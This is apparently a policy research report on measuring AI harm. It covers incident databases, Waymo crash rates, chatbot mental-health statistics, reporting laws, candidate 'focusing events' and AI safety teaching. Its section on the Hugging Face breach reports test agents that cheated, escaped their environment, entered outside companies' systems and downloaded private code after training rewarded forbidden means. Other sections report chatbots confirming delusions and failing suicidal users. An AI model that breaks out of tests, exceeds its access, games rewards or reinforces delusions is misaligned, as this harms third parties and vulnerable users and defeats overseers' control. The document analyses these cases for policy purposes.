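| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
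| Individual cases among them, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

The team estimates that the number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds, far less than the nearly tenfold rise in harm that a journalist could have reported from the OECD entries. The share of conversations that went badly fell from an estimated 60% to 33%, but total harm still grew because many more people used chatbots.

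The estimates in the last row are probably much too high. The team multiplied the number of conversations by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests of its models, but OpenAI had picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. The downward trend is more believable than the totals, since newer models did better on the same kind of test. Even so, when the team allowed for uncertainty in its inputs, it found only a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling.

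Incident databases can still establish a minimum number of incidents and show what kinds of failure occur, but their coverage is uneven. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case is likely to appear if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

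### Crashes per million miles

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the best denominator for measuring harm, which is miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled as the company expanded its fleet, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. An incident database would have shown only the increase in crashes.

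The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published an independent comparison in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Over that distance Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police:

64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

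Human drivers in the same places and years had a rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, so chance could move it by about a quarter in either direction, which would still leave it far below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

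The researchers used a lot of judgement to arrive at those 64 crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even small scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers removed duplicates and false alarms and then decided which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes across all companies. Even if they had wrongly discarded one Waymo crash for each one they kept, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56 and still be 37% below the human rate.

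Human drivers in the same cities also provide a control group, which the New York hospital study lacked. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo decides where and when its cars drive.

Waymo has since published larger numbers of its own. In September 2026 it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the same reduction as a percentage. Together these figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. On its safety page, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 47, in data up to March 2026. That implies only about three actual crashes, so a few more would change the percentage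 noticeably.

A crash rate also misses failures that don't end in a crash. The AI Incident Database lists Waymo cars that reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks, obstructed an ambulance and entered a flooded road. The database gives no rate for these events, but someone who looked only at crashes would not know to measure them.

The driving data cover only Waymo's product, and the company itself supplied the mileage. They also show AI doing less harm than human drivers, so they could not help a reformer alarm a profession as the Institute of Medicine did. An instructor could still use them to teach students how to measure safety.

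### What samples of chatbot conversations show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The company then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society used that figure to convert the first two percentages below into numbers of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
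|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because some people show more than one sign. The second row is higher than the 490,000 in the *International AI Safety Report* only because the report assumes fewer users (700 million).

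Like the 490,000, these are numbers of people in distress, whatever the cause. To estimate harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly and what happened to those users afterwards.

OpenAI estimates that recent changes reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it does not publish the rate it started from. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad reply each week, the changes would have cut their number from 120,000 to 42,000; if it had been one in a hundred, from 12,000 to 4,200. Deciding what counts as a bad reply is also difficult. Clinicians who rated the replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

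The percentages are uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% in the second row. Outsiders cannot check the figures because only OpenAI has the conversations.

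Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere came closer to measuring harm by looking at what the chatbot did as well as at the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest. The most serious rating for "reality distortion potential" covered conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, for example by telling users they were right about being under surveillance. It applied to 0.076% of conversations. If a large chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would give 76,000 such conversations daily.

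Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found it in about 720 conversations, or 0.048% of the sample. This is much better evidence of harm than a sign of distress. The figure is probably an undercount, because many users would never return to tell Claude what they had done. But the researchers didn't contact the users, and they had no comparison to show how many would have acted on the same belief without a chatbot.

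The ratings are also rough. The researchers report that the model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If humans rated a conversation "moderate" and the model rated it "severe", that counts as a success. The researchers published the instructions they gave the model, so another laboratory could apply them to its own chatbot, but checking the Claude result would require access to Anthropic's data.

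Academics can avoid this obstacle by using conversations that are already public. *WildChat* is a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that in 79% of the WildChat cases where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most of these failures would therefore never reach an incident database or a company that waited for complaints. Anyone can repeat the analysis, although people who agree to have their conversations published may not use ChatGPT the way others do. The paper also counts a failure whether or not it injured anyone.

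Medical records are another independent source. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, according to PsyPost. They found 38 whose chatbot use had "potentially harmful consequences for their mental health", as The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* reports. That is about 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, because the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in a week. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that the cases they found were only "the tip of the iceberg". The researchers also stressed that the study did not show that chatbots had caused the harm.

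*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar review at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in 61% of those cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis.

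These two studies come closest to the Harvard team's method, because the researchers worked from patients' records and did not depend on a developer for data. But neither includes the number of patients who used chatbots without trouble. Some doctors have begun asking new patients about AI use, according to The Wall Street Journal. These questions will increase the number of recorded cases even if chatbots do no more harm than before, but they will also start to supply the missing denominator.

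### What the reporting laws will add

New laws will require some companies to report incidents, rather than leaving journalists to find them. Mengesha and colleagues describe two such duties in the EU AI Act, as of May 2026. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in hiring and education, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

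California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require incident reports from only a few developers of the most advanced models. The reports cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The team found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI.

These reports should be better evidence than press coverage in one respect, because a company can see things that no journalist can, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment without doing any public damage. But a system designed for rare and severe events will leave out most of the cases in the incident databases. Under the American laws, for example, a developer would not have to report a voice-cloning scam that cost a family its savings. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident, which excludes many harms that most people would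 consider serious.

Outsiders may see little of what companies report, because none of these laws requires the reports to be made public. In Europe, no authority has the job of combining reports sent to different offices, so a researcher who wanted a European total might have to ask each office separately. The EU also requires companies to monitor their systems after release. This could produce data on use as well as harm, but the law does not specify how to analyse the data.

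US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars since 2021, but not how many miles those cars drive. IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile. Incident reports from chatbot developers will have the same gap unless the developers also disclose how many people use their systems, and for what.

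## Which AI incident came closest to a focusing event?

A focusing event, in Birkland's sense, is sudden, harmful and known to everyone at once. It can prompt action even when nobody knows how often such harm occurs. Congress did not need to know how many tankers had sailed safely before it responded to the Exxon Valdez spill. An AI incident could therefore change minds even though nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the incident databases.

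Three kinds of case are plausible candidates.

| Case | Who suffered harm | Is the cause agreed? | What officials had done by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face and users of at least two other services; no physical injuries | Partly: OpenAI's models did it, but people disagree about whether to blame the models or the engineers | Bills, inquiries and a Senate hearing, but no federal law |
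| Deaths and delusions linked to chatbots | Users, some of them children, and their families | No: the companies dispute it | A California law and lawsuits by nine states |
| Strike on a school in Minab, Iran, February 2026 | About 120 children, who died | No: the part AI played is disputed | No published Pentagon findings |

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models being tested had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on the test and that OpenAI was running them without their usual guardrails. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and had announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

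Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models accessed some internal data at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service. The breach harmed those affected but physically hurt nobody. For the wider public it was a near miss, because similar models breaking into a hospital's systems could have done much more harm.

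Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents in the test and that roughly 700 took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents were working together, so the breach counts as one event rather than a 7% failure rate. A useful rate would be the share of all such tests that end in a breach, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how many tests there have been. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many more incidents may never become public.

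Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded within two days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

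Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and one that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and OpenAI's investigation found that an unreleased model was mainly responsible.

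Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The European Commission's AI Office demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI had itself reported the breach to that office. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated at length and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

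Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it accepted that the breach was serious.

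In its account of the breach, published in August, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" to the company and the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Cris Thomas, a security specialist at the software firm Semgrep, answered that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made a similar point more gently, saying that engineers sometimes make mistakes. He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which runs unattended but causes trouble if it leaks or somebody puts in the wrong product.

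OpenAI's findings support both accounts. Staff saw warning signs weeks earlier and decided the test could continue, which was a human mistake. But OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because it had sometimes rewarded models that reached a goal by forbidden means. That is a fault in how engineers set up the training, and better security around the test would not have fixed it.

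### Deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both boys had confided in a chatbot for months.

By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued it that month, as Florida's had done in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

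In reply, OpenAI told the states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with them on rules for the whole industry. In a November 2025 court filing in the Raine case, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, arguing that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s that month. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's.

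A civil court could produce something close to the Harvard team's judgements of cause. Jurors decide whether the defendant "more likely than not" caused the harm, the same threshold the Harvard physicians used when they read hospital charts. The families often have a transcript, so jurors can read what the chatbot wrote. They would still have to judge whether the child would otherwise have lived, which a transcript can't establish. If the parties settle, nobody makes that judgement, and each trial covers only one death.

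Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told a conference in June 2026 that causal relationships in this area are "hard to prove". According to *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), he explained that proof of harm from social media came only after whistleblowers and internal studies, and that harm from chatbots is even harder to prove because the conversations are one-to-one. Strait wanted to know how often children ask chatbots about self-harm, how the systems respond and how the children change over time. Without that information, he warned, people would be left with "horrible cases" and no way to tell how preventable they were.

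These deaths do not fit Birkland's definition well. They happen one at a time, in private, and the public usually learns of them months later from a lawsuit. The public learned of Betsy Lehman's overdose similarly late, about three months after she died. Even so, the chatbot cases helped to produce a California law, signed in October 2025, that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children that they are talking to software. Garcia had campaigned for it. A likely reason is that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children", as Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said when she spoke alongside Strait.

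### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that relies partly on AI, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US officials quoted in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this strike, The Next Web reported that month.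 The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

These statements could all be true at once. A database may have held an old description of the building, the software may have passed it on correctly, and an officer may have approved the target. Outdated information can also cause deaths without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps. To attribute the Minab deaths to AI, investigators would need to show that a slower process with more human checking would have caught the error.

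The pace of the strikes suggests this but does not prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team could hardly have looked at each one, but 100 teams working in parallel would have had 2.4 hours per target. The military knows how many people checked the targets and when someone last updated the school's entry, but outsiders can't examine those records the way the New York physicians examined hospital charts.

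Minab is by far the deadliest single incident of the three, with about 120 children dead. It is also the hardest to learn from, because an engineer trying to prevent a repeat would not know whether to work on the data, the model or the time allowed for human review.

### Do visible incidents make statistics unnecessary?

Many people in AI safety expected governments to act only after an incident. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some experts had been waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI" because officials dismissed predictions. Mario Herger, a technology researcher quoted in The Independent, wrote in 2021 that AI safety would become a priority only after an attack had killed thousands of people or stolen hundreds of billions of euros.

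The July breach killed no one but produced a bill in two days, so Herger was too pessimistic about attention. A legislator who dismisses the probability of extinction as a guess can't dismiss a break-in that both companies have confirmed. "These are our warning shots," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators in September. He also said that no human had been in the loop and nobody had intended the attack.

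Timing also helped. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge thought that the breach might not prompt regulation on its own, but it came a few months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials with its ability to find weaknesses in software. Employees of the leading laboratories published their own appeal a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the panel where Strait and Whitehead spoke, had similarly argued in June, before the breach, that the biggest event does not always drive regulation, and that timing, public pressure, press coverage and the way shocks combine all matter.

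Sceptics reply that attention fades before anything changes, and Congress has given them plenty of evidence. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years, but little followed. By mid-September 2026 senators had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Later that month the Senate blocked one of them, Kennedy's proposal for an emergency shutdown mechanism (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

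But the legislation had stalled while people were still talking about the breach. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, House Democrats made Lieu chair of their caucus, and he was pressing for a vote before the end of the year. Some senators hesitated because of China, and more attention to the breach would not resolve the disagreement over how China would act. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

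A better objection is that an incident can lead lawmakers to the wrong remedy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI described its own failure of control as proof of how powerful its models were, and that Congress accepted this description. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine too powerful to contain. On Klonick's reading, however, the company had lowered its safeguards and built a poor container. The appropriate measures would then be compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders, none of which depends on believing that AI is about to escape human control.

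Her account of OpenAI's motives has looked less convincing since August, when the company published a list of missed warnings and flaws in its training, which is poor publicity. But she is right about the remedy. A shutdown power that does not apply to tests or unreleased models would have done nothing in July. The bill does require incident reports, one of the things she asks for, but that requirement also leaves out tests and unreleased models.

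Other critics object to the kill switch for different reasons. Bill Gates says that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and would prefer compulsory monitoring. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that hasty rules could delay the models that defenders need. Hugging Face first tried to fight off the attack with a commercial American model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, so the company turned to an open model from China.

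### The view from Hugging Face

In an August interview, Delangue declined to endorse the kill switch (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He said that cyberattacks must stay illegal when an AI agent carries them out, and that companies should be accountable for their agents. He also called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by agents, including the engineers' instructions and the steps the agents took, so that others could tell whether a person, the system or the AI had gone wrong. By September he had concluded that existing cyber law is probably sufficient to govern AI, according to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026).

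His opinion matters because his company was the main victim. He also has a commercial interest, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which strict rules could limit. Criminal law is hard to apply to the incident. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of what a human meant to do, and OpenAI's staff did not mean to break into Hugging Face. Ohm thought that state negligence law and other existing rules might apply, but expected years of confusing cases. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

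The California lawsuit is therefore a useful test of Delangue's view. If the court applies the state's computer-access law to a company whose agents broke in against the company's wishes, the gap in existing law is smaller than Ohm feared. Even then, a court can only respond to attacks that someone discovers and reports, so disclosure matters whoever is right.

### When earlier warning shots led to action

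In Kingdon's account, an event is only one of three requirements for policy change. People must recognise a problem, someone must have a workable solution ready, and the politics must be favourable, all at the same time. Some well-known disasters fit this pattern.

In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission investigated, and the nuclear regulator then reformed operator training and emergency planning. By December the industry had founded its own institute to set standards and inspect plants. No treaty followed, because the harm did not cross a border and Americans could fix the failures themselves.

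The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months countries had agreed on two conventions for warning and helping one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. The 2011 accident at Fukushima got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international plan.

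The response to ozone depletion shows how long preparation can take. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then a United Nations body had laid the groundwork for an agreement, and the largest manufacturer expected to profit from substitutes.

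A few famous cases cannot show how often warning shots succeed, and historians can nearly always find preparation before a success. Still, the pattern fits AI so far. California's chatbot bill was already before the legislature when the Raines sued, and it became law within two months. It required modest measures that a company could adopt. After the July breach, lawmakers had to write their main bill in days, experts disagreed about the remedy, and no agency had experience supervising tests inside AI laboratories.

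The breach came closest to a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It was sudden and unusual, officials and the public learned of it at the same time, and nobody disputes whose models caused it. Three Mile Island also suggests that a near miss can change training even if nobody dies. But the nuclear reforms followed an investigation that attributed the accident partly to poor preparation of the operators. The AI Kill Switch Act treats the breach as a problem of powerful machines, and it would change what companies build and report without changing engineers' training.

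The chatbot deaths look more like the medical errors of the 1990s. They are scattered and private, and each has a disputed cause, but they have already led to a law and left many families whose grief the public can understand. Lehman's death prepared the public for a national estimate of deaths from medical error, which came almost five years later, but nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate for chatbots.

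## What do machine learning courses teach about safety, and did any candidate change it?

Most American degrees in AI require a course in machine learning, and a minority also require one in AI ethics. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete count. It used software to search the websites of 569 US institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. It found 73 majors and 89 minors in AI, and by April 2026 full requirements were available for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

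Of the 66 majors, 77% require a machine learning course and 25 (37.9%) require a course in AI ethics. Of the 87 minors, 21 (24.1%) require AI ethics. Minors have less room for it, because 59 of them name only one course that every student must take. Muzny and colleagues sorted the AI courses into thirteen types, none of which is safety. A required safety course would probably appear under ethics or "miscellaneous", so we can't tell from these counts how many majors require one.

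It also doesn't show that 25 departments added ethics to an existing degree. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found only 19 US universities offering a bachelor's degree in AI as of 2023. The two counts used different methods, but most of the 73 majors were probably created after the pause letter. Including an ethics course in a new degree is much easier than adding one to an established degree, because the committee doesn't have to take time from a colleague's subject. Most machine learning students take ordinary computer science degrees, whose requirements Muzny and colleagues did not analyse.

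### What an ethics requirement covers

An ethics course does not necessarily teach safety or alignment. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) treat ethics and safety as related but distinct. They define safety education as teaching students to recognise common failures of AI systems, plan tests for them and propose practical remedies, and say that ethics concerns values, norms and effects on society.

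Fairness is the main concern in some ethics teaching. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) scored 24 US syllabi against 20 criteria, all about fairness or inclusive teaching. They looked for syllabi using search phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", so their sample can't show how common this focus is.

In *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), Garrett, Beard and Fiesler looked at a wider range of topics in 31 standalone AI ethics courses. Bias appeared in 87% of them, and the future of AI, including the possibility of superintelligence, in 26%. Some courses discussed AI as a threat to human existence, three years before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk.

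Since AI safety in the broad sense includes discrimination, the 25 majors with an ethics requirement probably teach part of the subject. But a student could meet that requirement by studying a biased hiring model and never learn how to test whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves.

A lecture about a harm does not always teach students how to prevent it. An engineer who knows that a model can discriminate still has to know where in the training process to intervene. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) examined six courses in depth in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*. All six covered harms to society, but some did not trace them to choices about data, models or testing. Six courses are too few to generalise from.

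### Separate courses on AI safety

Universities have created several electives on AI safety. Tan and colleagues reviewed some of them in a scan they call "illustrative rather than exhaustive". Courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon explain how models work, teach safety concepts such as resistance to hostile inputs, and have students practise testing models or analysing their failures. Students run the Berkeley course. The lecture list for Stanford's CS120 (Stanford, 2024) includes human preferences, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the supervision of advanced AI.

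Tan and colleagues taught their own seven-week elective, which involved no programming, to 35 students at a Japanese university. Each team chose a topic and planned how to test for its risks and reduce them. Of the 19 students who answered a survey, 16 felt they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aim in ethics and safety reasoning. This is encouraging, but the survey measured the students' confidence rather than their skill.

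Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), the university's first course on AI safety, requires more technical work. Its teacher, Boaz Barak, announced it in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Applicants had to reproduce a version of an experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Barak emphasizes measurement, quoting the saying "You can't improve what you don't measure". The measurements are mostly of how models behave in tests, such as whether they cheat, and don't include counts of people harmed by AI.

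The course would be hard to turn into a requirement. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg reports that about 70 students took it, with one professor and four assistants. About half the students were experienced undergraduates, but Rinberg thinks it would have gone less well as an undergraduate course, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and cared little about grades. A required course with 500 students would need about 29 assistants at the same ratio of assistants to students.

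Most of these electives also assume that students already know machine learning. Harvard expects applicants to be familiar with loss functions and gradient descent and to be able to train a basic neural network. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* recommends a graduate machine learning course beforehand. In Germany, the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is for master's students. A student who takes only the standard machine learning course will not see this material unless the teacher includes some of it.

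### Inside the standard course

Before 2023, few machine learning teachers covered safety. Garrett and colleagues drew on an earlier review of nearly 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at 20 leading US computer science departments. Only 12% of the technical courses mentioned any ethics topic in the syllabus or description, even though the reviewers counted generously. Garrett's team also looked at 20 technical courses that did mention ethics. Most left it to the last two classes, and one syllabus included it "if time allows".

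Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics in these technical courses. Garrett and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often treat them as mathematical concepts, which may be why they fit. Suppose that a bank's model approves 60% of loan applicants from group A and 45% from group B. A teacher can ask students to retrain the model so that it lowers a sum:

average loss + λ × (difference between the two approval rates)

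With λ at zero, this is the ordinary training problem from the start of the course. As students raise λ, the gap of 15 percentage points should shrink and the model will usually make more errors, so they can plot the gap against the error rate. The exercise needs no new mathematics and is easy to grade. It leaves out much, including whether equal approval rates are the right aim, and Garrett and colleagues warn that this kind of treatment tends to ignore the social setting. But it introduces students to a harm in the part of the course where they learn to build models.

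Several well-known introductory courses still have purely technical descriptions. Stanford's *CS229* (2026) covers supervised and unsupervised learning, learning theory and reinforcement learning, with applications such as robotic control and speech recognition. Its public description does not mention safety, alignment or ethics, although Stanford keeps the detailed syllabus behind a login.

For autumn 2026, MIT's *Basic Information About 6.390* lists linear models, neural networks and gradient-based methods. MIT's *Lecture* (2026) page for 7 December is headed "Optional topic(s)", which could include safety. An unofficial copy of Berkeley's *CS 189/289A* (2025) page has a much longer description, ranging from clustering to large language models, but it also omits safety and ethics, apart from a general statement that the course will discuss emerging topics.

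Other universities include ethics or safety in their machine learning courses. The University of Massachusetts' *COMPSCI 389* (2026), also an introduction to machine learning, spends roughly a third of its time on "real-world considerations like ethics, safety, and fairness" and the rest on supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Northeastern University's *DS 4400 — Machine Learning and Data Mining I* (2026) introduces ethical considerations alongside regression and deep learning. Carnegie Mellon covers safety, security and fairness extensively in *Machine Learning in Production (17-445/17-645/17-745) / AI Engineering (11-695)* (2026), but that course is for students who already have some experience with data.

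These few courses are not a random sample, and a teacher can discuss safety without listing it in the course description. They do show that a course can fit safety in alongside technical material, since a Massachusetts student still learns regression, neural networks and backpropagation. Nobody seems to have repeated the review behind the 12% figure, so it is unknown whether the share has risen since 2020.

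### Did a candidate cause any of this?

No published study appears to trace a change in a required course to the pause letter, the extinction-risk statement, the *International AI Safety Report* or an AI incident. The evidence is indirect: when the courses began, what their teachers assign and why they say they teach the subject.

Some of the teaching predates the 2023 texts, so they cannot have caused it. Carnegie Mellon has offered its production course since 2019. In spring 2021, a machine learning course at the University of Washington spent its fourth week on societal impact, bias and fairness. In autumn 2022, a lecturer in a technical course at Princeton introduced alignment by asking GPT-3, an early language model, for risk-free investments. Depending on the prompt's framing, the model recommended a house, or gold and cryptocurrency, or declined to comment. The lecturer attributed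 this to the model's training, which had taught it to continue text rather than tell the truth.

The Center for AI Safety produced teaching material before it issued the extinction-risk statement. Its 2022 course on machine learning safety included lectures, readings and assignments, a format that would make universities more likely to teach it, according to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. If a professor later used that material, the Center would have changed the professor's course, but not through its statement.

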